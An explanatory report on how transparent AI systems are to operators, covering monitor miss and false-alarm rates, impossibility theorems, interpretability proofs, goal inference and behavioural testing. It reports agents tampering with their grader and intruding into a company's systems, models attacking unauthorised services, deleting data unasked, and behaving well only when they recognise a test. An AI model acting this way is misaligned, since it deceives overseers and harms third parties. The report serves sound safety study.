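# How transparent AI systems can be to their operators, and how much monitoring error control can tolerate

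## Transparency, monitoring and control: what the terms mean

The operator of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the person or organisation that trains it, runs it, and can correct or stop it. Most of today's leading systems are large language models. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well on a very large body of text and tasks. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, operators can't look it up in a design document. When developers connect a model to tools, so that it can run code, send messages or change files over many steps, it becomes an agent, and its errors have direct effects outside the conversation. Operators manage these systems much as engineers manage other complicated machinery, by setting a goal, observing what the system does, and correcting any difference between the two.

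Transparency here means how accurately, completely and promptly an operator can tell what a system is doing and what goals it is pursuing. In AI policy, the word more often refers to what companies disclose to the public. A company can publish long reports about a model it understands poorly, so transparency in the second sense doesn't guarantee transparency in the first.

### Control and the control loop

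Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that much of the writing on "loss of control" never defines what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. The goal has to be plausibly attainable, and the person has to be able to reach it reliably, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. The goal also can't be something that happens by itself, like the sunrise.

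Most definitions are narrower and concern only the machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) similarly describes an operator who can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Chin and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes AI disrupting something people depend on, such as the food supply, even if no AI system gains control of anything. The most useful definition for an operator lies between these. Control is the ability to set goals for a system and achieve them, including by correcting or halting it. An operator who can switch a system off but cannot get it to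 do the intended work has only partial control.

Chin and colleagues argue that reaching a goal in a changing environment requires a control loop with three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Their running example is an office thermostat. Someone sets a target of 20°C, give or take 2°C. A sensor reads the temperature, the device compares the reading with the target and switches the heating on or off, and the next reading shows the effect of that correction. The loop can fail even when no part is broken, for instance if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the sensor takes only one reading a year.

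Barrett and colleagues describe the same loop in the terms of STPA, a method of hazard analysis from safety-critical industries. A controller sends commands through an actuator to a controlled process, and a sensor reports the state of that process. When the process contains an AI model, the controller is typically the operator's staff. Their actuators include changes to the model's standing instructions, new safeguards on its interface, a replacement model and, in extreme cases, emergency shutdown. Monitoring serves as the sensor. The controller also has a "process model", which a thermostat hardly needs. It consists of the staff's beliefs about how the system works and how it will respond to a command. If those beliefs are mistaken, the staff can make the wrong correction even when the sensor's reading is good.

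STPA also sorts command failures into four types. The controller may fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Monitoring errors lead directly to these failures. If a monitor overlooks sabotage, the controller doesn't give the necessary command, and if the monitor raises a false alarm, staff interrupt work that was going well.

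### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, see this as a practical problem, because a rule that demands "human oversight" is hard to follow or enforce if nobody can say what it consists of. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers reviews after the fact and work at the level of management and policy, which aim to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives against future ones. For example, a filter that blocks a forbidden command as an agent issues it is control, while a review of last week's commands or a right of appeal against an automated decision is oversight.

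Some cases are hard to classify as either oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood count an alarm that alerts a person to unusual activity as oversight, but the alarm prevents nothing unless that person can intervene, so preventive oversight always relies on control. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can be seen as one system that controls its own output, or as a production system with oversight added.

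Chin and colleagues place sensing inside control, whereas Manheim and Homewood place much of the observation under oversight. The disagreement is mostly about labels. Both control and oversight need observation, and in practice they differ in when it arrives. An operator can use a flag for control if it arrives while the agent is still working, but only for oversight if it arrives a week later.

### Records, understanding and what an operator can observe

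An operator that trains its own model holds every weight and can log every word and command the model produces. The weights, together with the input and some deliberate randomness, determine everything the model outputs, but people cannot read a purpose directly from these billions of numbers. Similarly, Manheim and Homewood write that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened. They use "understanding" to cover a system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. They compare the instruments that help with this to a car's speedometer, which gives a driver a better measure of speed than looking out of the window.

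*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) separates these matters in its ten principles for managing AI agents, which list auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight individually. An operator may satisfy one but not another. The paper also notes that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that human operators may then struggle to understand the oversight itself.

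People can directly observe three kinds of evidence about an AI system, which are its outward behaviour, its chain of thought and its internal activity. Outward behaviour is everything the system puts out, including answers, code, commands, messages to other agents and changes to files. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which a person or another program can read. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it can observe, most often from this text. Internal activity is the pattern of numbers that arises inside the model as it computes. People can learn little by looking at these numbers, but researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to detect a property such as deception. A company that rents a model from its developer can usually see the outward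 behaviour and perhaps some form of the chain of thought, but not the internal activity.

An operator would most like to observe the system's goal, but can only infer it. Chin and colleagues note that a goal need not be explicit anywhere. Observers can attribute one based on past decisions, without settling whether the system has experiences or wants anything in the human sense. Here, "pursuing" a goal has only this functional meaning.

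The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. Barrett and colleagues describe the general problem as one in which the operator believes that training optimised a model for X, but the training rewarded something slightly different and the tests do not distinguish the two. Suppose a company wants a customer-service agent that resolves complaints, but its training rewarded closed tickets. If every closed ticket in the tests is also a resolved complaint, the tests cannot distinguish the two goals. The difference appears later, when the agent deals with customers it can persuade to give up. Barrett and colleagues also describe a harder version, in which a model behaves well during evaluation because it can recognise the evaluation, and behaves differently when detection is less likely.

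### Perfect transparency and how monitoring falls short of it

Perfect transparency would mean that operators could get a correct and timely answer about what the system is pursuing and what it will do in every situation. Covering every situation is the hard part because it includes situations that have not yet arisen, and mathematical proofs bear on whether any method could do this. Real monitoring falls short of perfect transparency in four ways.

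The observation can be wrong. Chin and colleagues mention the automated Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not accurately classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. In AI monitoring, the equivalent is a chain of thought that an operator can easily read but that misstates the reason for an action.

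Monitoring can be incomplete. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app will systematically miss many elderly passengers, which is worse than losing a random tenth of the data. A monitor that reads an agent's code but not its messages to other agents has the same kind of gap.

Monitoring can also be too late. A political party that relies on a poll from before a scandal has figures that were accurate but are now out of date. Similarly, an operator who reviews an agent's logs the next day may be too late to prevent damage that the agent did in an hour.

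Finally, nobody may read the record. Even if it is accurate, complete and timely, it can sit in storage or go to an employee whose job is to click "approve". Manheim and Homewood warn about arrangements like this, in which a person is nominally "in the loop" but the system leaves no room for their judgement. Having too much to read has much the same effect.

People can read good information about a system and still fail to control it. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger of launching in cold weather, but NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, launched anyway. Transparency supplies only the sensing part of a control loop, which also needs decision and intervention.

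### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A monitor is any person, program or model that inspects a system and flags suspected misconduct. Two numbers describe its errors. The miss rate is the share of real misconduct that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent activity that it wrongly flags. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 10 of which are misconduct, and a monitor inspects them all with these results:

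| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent activity | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 2 out of 10 acts of misconduct, or 20%. The false alarm rate is 99 out of 990 innocent actions, or 10%. Because innocent actions are so much more common, only 8 of the 107 flags are for real misconduct, about one in thirteen. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this monitor is right about 899 of the 1,000 actions, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 990.

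Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the score above which an action is flagged. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. Flagging everything would eliminate misses, but the staff would have to read all 1,000 actions. The calculation must therefore include reading time. If the staff can examine only 50 of the 107 flags and pick them at random, they will on average see fewer than 4 of the 10 cases of misconduct. This raises the miss rate from 20% for the monitor alone to about 63% for the whole process.

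### Drift

Both rates describe a monitor and a system at one moment, but systems change. A system drifts when its behaviour or goals move further and further from what its operators intend. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include "model and behavior drift" among their seven indicators of possible loss of control. They describe it as a gradual weakening of alignment (the match between what a system pursues and what people intend) over cycles of deployment. Chin and colleagues give the human example of a research community that sets out to publish good research and slides towards publishing as much as possible, without anyone having decided on the change.

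A gap can also open while the model stays the same, because circumstances may change so that an instruction no longer serves the operator's purpose. Barrett and colleagues add that the operator's understanding of the system also goes out of date, and that organisations grow complacent when nothing has gone wrong for a while. An observation is therefore reliable only for a limited time, and the operator has to check again sooner when drift is faster.

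### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Knowing an AI system's goal, detecting its misconduct and having time to act after detection are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a case like this, a filter could in principle block an unauthorised connection even if nobody knew the agents' goal, and an operator who knew it exactly might still miss the harmful request among thousands of ordinary ones.

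Time is a matter of simple addition. Correction works only if

observation delay + decision delay + intervention delay < time until the harm is irreversible.

If a monitor takes 2 minutes to flag an action, an employee takes 20 to respond and revoking access takes 1, the full response takes 23 minutes. That is fast enough to interrupt a document leak that runs over a week, but too slow to stop the deletion of a database that has no backup. Barrett and colleagues point out that when a system acts much faster than its controllers can react, the controllers have to act on predictions, and their predictions of a complex system may be poor. An operator who cannot wait for misconduct to occur has to know beforehand what the system will do, which brings back the question of its goals.

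Anyone who relies on monitoring still needs to know whether transparency can ever be perfect, in principle or with the methods operators have today, and how wrong, late or partial observation can be before correction fails.

The thermostat can tolerate some monitoring error, and how much depends on the width of the permitted band and on how tightly the heating holds the reading. Suppose the heating keeps the reading within 1°C of the 20°C target. If the sensor reads 1°C too high, the room stays between 18 and 20°C, inside the permitted band. If it reads 3°C too high, the room stays between 16 and 18°C while the display looks normal. Human judgement of AI behaviour may have a similar limit. Lo and Zhao model AI systems that depend on human support and compete with one another, and in their model competition favours no alignment at all if human judgement falls below a minimum accuracy.

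## What mathematical results rule out, and what they leave possible

Several mathematical results bear on whether an AI system could ever be perfectly transparent to its operator. The oldest dates from the 1930s and concerns all computer programs, while more recent ones concern explanations of neural networks and the inference of goals from behaviour. Each result holds only under certain conditions, though people sometimes cite them as proof that nobody can understand or control advanced AI. Operators can avoid some of these limits by using more resources to get an answer or by building a different kind of system.

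### No test works for every program

In the 1930s the mathematicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker could always predict this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

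In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this from halting to almost everything else a program might do. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever send a customer's password to a stranger. The theorem doesn't cover features of a program's text, such as its length, which is easy to check.

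The proof works by showing that anyone with a perfect behaviour test could also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a company has a test that correctly labels every program as safe or unsafe, where "unsafe" means that the program will at some point send a forbidden message.
2. Someone brings the company a program T and an input I, and wants to know whether T stops on I.
3. The company's engineers write a new program. It runs T on I inside a sealed simulation, ignores the result, and then sends the forbidden message.
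4. If T stops, the new program goes on to send the message and is unsafe. If T runs forever, the new program never gets that far and is safe.
5. The label on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. No procedure can do this for every T and I, so the test in step 1 cannot exist.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) uses the same construction, with harm to humans in place of the forbidden message. It defines a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people, as "containable" if some strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Any such strategy needs a general test for harm, and no such test can exist. The argument assumes that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world.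 *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* combines Turing's result with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour.

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, is similarly pessimistic, but for different reasons. He uses "monitorability" to mean the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities, for any input, early enough to intervene, which differs from how researchers who study chains of thought use the term. He argues that large models acquire abilities that nobody thought to test for, that a system might cooperate only until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating, and that it might act differently when people are watching. He also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to compute every step.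 Predicting such a system's behaviour could take as long as the behaviour itself, so even a correct prediction would come too late to prevent it. Yampolskiy also cites cryptographic work showing that whoever trains a model can in some cases hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. Most of these arguments are reasons to expect difficulty, not proofs that monitoring must fail. Yampolskiy calls accurate advance monitoring "likely to be impossible", but accepts that developers may be able to predict specific capabilities.

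### What an operator can still check

Rice's theorem concerns a single test for all programs, whereas an operator needs to check only the system it has built. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the example of the "busy beaver", a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, there were about 40 machines with five internal states that researchers believed would run forever but had not been able to prove would do so. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The collaboration didn't need a universal method, but it did need years of work on machines far simpler than any neural network.

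The theorem also applies only to tests that always give a definite answer. A test that may answer "don't know" can be right about every program it approves. An operator who runs only approved programs then has a miss rate of zero, but will have false alarms, because the test will fail to approve some safe programs.

Another reply is that Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2<sup>M</sup> internal states, and if it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, an observer could follow it until it either stops or repeats. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept this but note that one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, allows 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states. The checking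 computer also has to be much larger than the one it checks, so the operator would need a still larger computer to check the checker. They suggest that designers aim for systems with something like 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities, which is still about a trillion trillion.

Melo and colleagues mainly propose restricting the design from the start. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, an operator can run all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and apply the judge to each output. This makes it decidable whether every output is acceptable, but an input of only 125 ordinary characters, or 1,000 bits, has about 10<sup>301</sup> possible values. They therefore prefer to put the judge inside the system,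 which returns a harmless default answer whenever the judge rejects an output. Every output then passes the judge by construction, but the system runs more slowly and sometimes gives a useless answer.

This guarantee covers a single output, but agents act over many steps. Melo and colleagues explain that even if a model always finishes, the whole system may never finish once developers put the model in a loop where it reads the result of each action and decides on the next. A judge that evaluates only the final result may then never have one to evaluate. They recommend forcing the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They concede that this does not make the system aligned and only makes it possible to check whether it is. Somebody still has to write the judge, and a judge that could recognise every harmful plan would already solve much of the operator's problem.

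Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted designs and rejected them for superintelligence. They argue that people would want such a machine to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that a system simple enough to verify could not do so. This argument is about usefulness, and it weakens if an operator can divide the work among smaller systems and check some of them. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and are confident for all practical purposes that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They think it is not obvious whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

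### How far exact checking reaches today

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove properties of particular networks. A typical property is that small changes to an image never change the label the network gives it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. It also says that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Still, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid advances, especially in a family of tools that calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on each neuron's value.

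When a proof would take too much computation, a statistical guarantee can replace it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to approximate the set of inputs for which a network's output has a desired property. Computing that set exactly is at least as hard as a large counting problem. The method uses randomised decision trees to propose regions of inputs and repeated sampling to refine them, and it gives guarantees that hold with high probability and a bounded error.

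Statistical guarantees leave room for rare failures. If an operator tests a system on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no failures, the operator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a day could fail up to 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that real inputs resemble the tested ones, so it offers no protection against someone who searches for inputs that cause failure.

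Both approaches also require the property to be stated mathematically. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a condition on inputs and outputs, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the model isn't pursuing a hidden goal".

### Exact explanations cannot always be short

Operators would usually settle for an explanation that a person can read instead of a proof about every input. These explanations have a different limit, because a model's behavior can be too irregular to describe both briefly and exactly. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant with a credit score above 600, apart from 5,000 exceptions that follow no pattern. "It approves scores above 600" is short but wrong for 5,000 people, and an exact explanation has to list them all.

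In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that an explanation significantly less complex than the AI system it explains must disagree with that system on at least one input. Rao treats both as functions from inputs to outputs and measures their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. If the two agreed on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the system, so the system would be no more complex than the explanation.

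Counting shows how rarely a function has a short exact explanation. There are fewer than 2<sup>k+1</sup> programs of at most k bits, so explanations of up to 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2<sup>1,001</sup> different functions. A system that answers yes or no based on just 20 yes-or-no questions can receive 1,048,576 different inputs, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> different functions it could compute. Almost none of them has an exact explanation of 1,000 bits or fewer. However, trained networks are not a random selection from these functions, and many may be far more regular than a random selection would be.

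The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which could concern an input that never arises in practice. Rao concludes that no regulator can demand unrestricted capability, explanations that humans can follow and negligible error together. That conclusion depends heavily on how the regulator measures error, since a single wrong answer among billions hardly affects an average. A single error matters more to an operator worried about rare, deliberate misconduct, because the one omitted exception could be the dangerous one.

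Kolmogorov complexity also differs from the size of a network. A network with a million weights may only find the larger of two numbers, which a single line can explain perfectly. Nor does Kolmogorov complexity measure how easily people can understand a model. A program containing a model's training data and exact training procedure could reproduce the model, and might be shorter than a list of its weights, but nobody would learn the model's purpose by reading the program.

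Rao's work also supports local explanations, which cover only inputs close to a particular case, such as one loan application and small variations on it. For any given limit on length, the best local explanations are on average at least as accurate as the best global one, since the global explanation can also serve as a local one. An operator may therefore get a short and accurate account of why an agent deleted a file, but even a thousand such accounts would not let the operator be certain about the next unfamiliar case.

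### What better understanding buys

Rao's theorem doesn't show how much accuracy an actual explanation loses as it gets shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures a related trade-off. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. The researchers turned such an explanation into a computer-assisted proof that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. They trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to test them all.

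They found that the networks worked in a simple way. The part of the network that decides which numbers to read gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and another part copies whatever has the most weight. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off, with averages over all 151 networks:

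| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible list | 2<sup>47</sup> (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation ("cubic") | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation ("sub-cubic") | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that if a network is right on certain lists with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the other lists that mix those numbers. This reduces computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation is only 16-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same in all three rows, and only the provable accuracy falls.

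The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that these parts behave in the worst possible way, even if they are small and usually harmless, and that their errors reinforce each other when the parts feed into one another. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, and the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel out in practice. Large models have many more layers in which the problem can build up.

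Better understanding of a network can improve this trade-off, though, at least in networks this small. When the explanation matched a network's internals more closely, a proof of the same length gave a stronger guarantee. Dropping a single technique for combining the explained parts reduced the sub-cubic guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, with little change in proof length.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a harder task. The networks received two ways of rearranging five objects and had to name the result of combining them. The proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier published explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. The checking program never reports more than the network's true accuracy,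 whatever explanation it receives. An operator could therefore accept an explanation from an untrusted source, even another AI system, because a false one would only produce a poor guarantee.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, released a set of small trained networks as test cases. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and other adjustable numbers, and the largest that the team more or less fully understands has 32. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), which carries ARC's announcement, mentions one with 432 that the team has failed to fully understand. Leading language models have billions of these adjustable numbers. Researchers can learn useful things about a model without meeting ARC's demanding standard,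 but perfect transparency would be at least as demanding.

ARC's longer-term plan drops the requirement that people be able to read the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average behavior. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first step. For simple, wide networks with random weights, the method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling, without running the network. Random networks have learned nothing, so this is still far from a trained model. If the approach works for trained models, an operator could get answers about a system without understanding it, but would have to trust the algorithm. This is compatible with Rao's theorem, which restricts only explanations much simpler than the system.

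### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

The limits so far concern what a system will do. Even complete and exact observations may not reveal what it is pursuing, as the example of the customer-service agent and its closed tickets can show. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for success, loses 3 for the effort of resolving a complaint and loses 1 for the effort of trying to talk a customer out of complaining. Discouraged customers give up, and persistent ones never do.

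| Customer and reward | Resolve the complaint | Talk the customer out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent, rewarded for resolved complaints | 7 | −1 |
| Persistent, rewarded for closed tickets | 7 | −1 |
| Easily discouraged, rewarded for resolved complaints | 7 | −1 |
| Easily discouraged, rewarded for closed tickets | 7 | 9 |

A single test with an easily discouraged customer would tell the two rewards apart, provided the agent doesn't recognise the situation as a test, but even a million tests with persistent customers would not.

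Better tests can solve that problem, but not a deeper one that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, an observer also has to assume something about how well the agent pursues that goal. For example, a person who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose. The same behaviour in every possible situation can come from an agent that pursues a goal competently, an agent that has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice, or an agent that follows fixed habits and has no goal.

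Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour does not reveal the goal behind it, because absurd combinations of goal and decision-making are about as simple as sensible ones. Anyone who can describe the behaviour needs only a few extra words to add "and it has no goal". An observer therefore also needs outside assumptions, such as that people who scream when burned dislike it.

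If two accounts predict the same actions in every situation, an operator who cares only about those actions can use either. The difference matters when the system changes. If the losing chess player takes lessons, only one account predicts that the player will begin to win. Developers regularly make models more capable, so an account that predicted the old model's actions perfectly may fail for its successor. Developers also know what they rewarded in training, which is useful evidence that an observer of a stranger lacks, although a model may learn something other than what they meant to reward.

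*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ambiguity about a goal remains with different kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision. A reward that gives 5 points for entering a room and takes away 5 for leaving adds nothing to any journey that begins and ends outside, although it looks like a preference for the room. But a reward that leads to the right decisions in one environment may lead to the wrong ones in another, so an observer has to know how the inferred goal will be used before judging whether the remaining ambiguity is acceptable. Uncertainty about goals also makes it difficult to label real examples of deception, which researchers need to test deception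 detectors.

### Looking inside does not always settle the matter

Evidence from a model's internal activity helps with some questions, because networks with the same outputs may compute them differently. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses networks that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Depending on their design, the networks learned one of two procedures, called the "clock" and the "pizza", and researchers could not tell which from the answers alone.

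However, the internal evidence can also support more than one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical functions and searched systematically for explanations. They found multiple circuits (parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own), multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and different algorithms that matched the internal states of the same network. All of these explanations passed the usual tests, so passing them doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

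Some of this disagreement may come from incomplete work rather than a limit in principle. Two research teams had studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed different algorithms. Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had overlooked, proposed an explanation that partly unified the two, and showed that it gave better guarantees. The length and tightness of proofs can therefore be used to rank rival explanations. They cannot ensure that only one explanation will rank highest, and the ranking concerns how a network computes an answer, which is different from what an agent wants.

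### Systems without a single stable goal

All attempts to find a system's goal assume that there is one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and several partners, examines whether capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. It divides a model's errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes when the model repeats a task. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

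For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 14 every time, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The second model's answers average exactly 10, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 100%. An observer could describe the first model as aiming at 14, but no wrong target would account for the second model's answers.

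Across all the tasks and leading models they measured, Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that making models larger is unlikely, on its own, to remove the incoherence. Operators have the most to lose on long tasks, and the finding suggests that they should prepare for erratic accidents there as well as for the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

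Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, does not settle whether the model has a goal. A system can pursue a fixed goal unreliably, or deliberately vary its methods. The share can also rise while bias stays the same. If bias contributes 1 unit of error throughout and variance grows from 1 unit to 9, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. A dangerous tendency that appears in a small, consistent fraction of cases could also be hard to see in an average over ordinary tasks.

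Still, if a model's behaviour depends on the wording of a request or on random choices during its work, the question of what it is pursuing may have no single correct answer. The most an operator could then reasonably ask for is a set of tendencies, with an estimate of how often each appears and under what conditions.

### The kinds of perfect transparency that these results exclude

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct yes or no about the behaviour of every possible AI system. An operator can still prove things about its own system, refuse systems that nobody can certify, or limit how long an agent runs. Rao's theorem rules out an explanation that is both much simpler than the system and right about every input. Accurate explanations of individual decisions are still possible, and so are exact explanations that are too long for anyone to read.

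The work on inferred goals shows that observation alone is not guaranteed to identify one true goal, however much behaviour an operator records. Operators can narrow the possibilities if they know how the system was trained, or if they run tests in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. If the system has no stable goal, even unlimited access would not produce the single answer that perfect transparency requires.

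None of these results sets a minimum miss rate for a monitor that watches a particular agent do a particular job. Exact proof is infeasible for most models now in use, because it would take too much computation and because nobody can write down the property to prove. Operators therefore depend on evidence that is sometimes wrong, and they need experiments to measure how often it is wrong.

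## What behavioural tests and written reasoning reveal

An operator can study a model's behaviour and chain of thought without access to its internal activity. Both kinds of evidence became harder to interpret during 2026 because newer models recognise tests more often and write down less of their reasoning.

### Tests cover few of the situations a model will meet

Developers test a model by putting it in many invented situations and counting how often it does something wrong. In use, the model could meet far more situations than these. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts were enough to describe an agent's situation, such as whether it holds an administrator's password or whether a deadline is close. They would allow more than a billion combinations, and 10,000 tests would cover about one in 100,000 of them. Testers therefore have to assume that a model behaves similarly in similar situations. That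 is often true, but nobody can say beforehand which differences will change the model's behaviour.

The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, show how much the choice of test can matter. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted a vulnerable service nearby that held the answer but was not an authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also simulated difficult hacking exercises, but in its version internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets, such as open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell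 to 2 of 500. An operator who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra reliably respects such limits, although OpenAI warns against that conclusion.

Operators can make tests more representative by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation up to the last turn. Astra and Sol then each produced a new ending, while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor rated the misconduct in each ending from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). The test covers only the kinds of work that employees had already requested.

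### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises this may behave well only when it expects somebody to check, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

When a model recognises a test, the operator loses less evidence if the model says so in writing. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, and in half of them it writes that it suspects a test. The operator can discard those and rely on the other 5,000, provided they were equally tempting. The failure rate that the operator cannot rule out then rises only from about 3 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. If the model recognises tests without writing so, the operator cannot tell which results to discard. In the worst case, the model recognises every test in which misconduct would be tempting, and the operator learns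 nothing from the 10,000 passes about how the model responds to temptation in real use.

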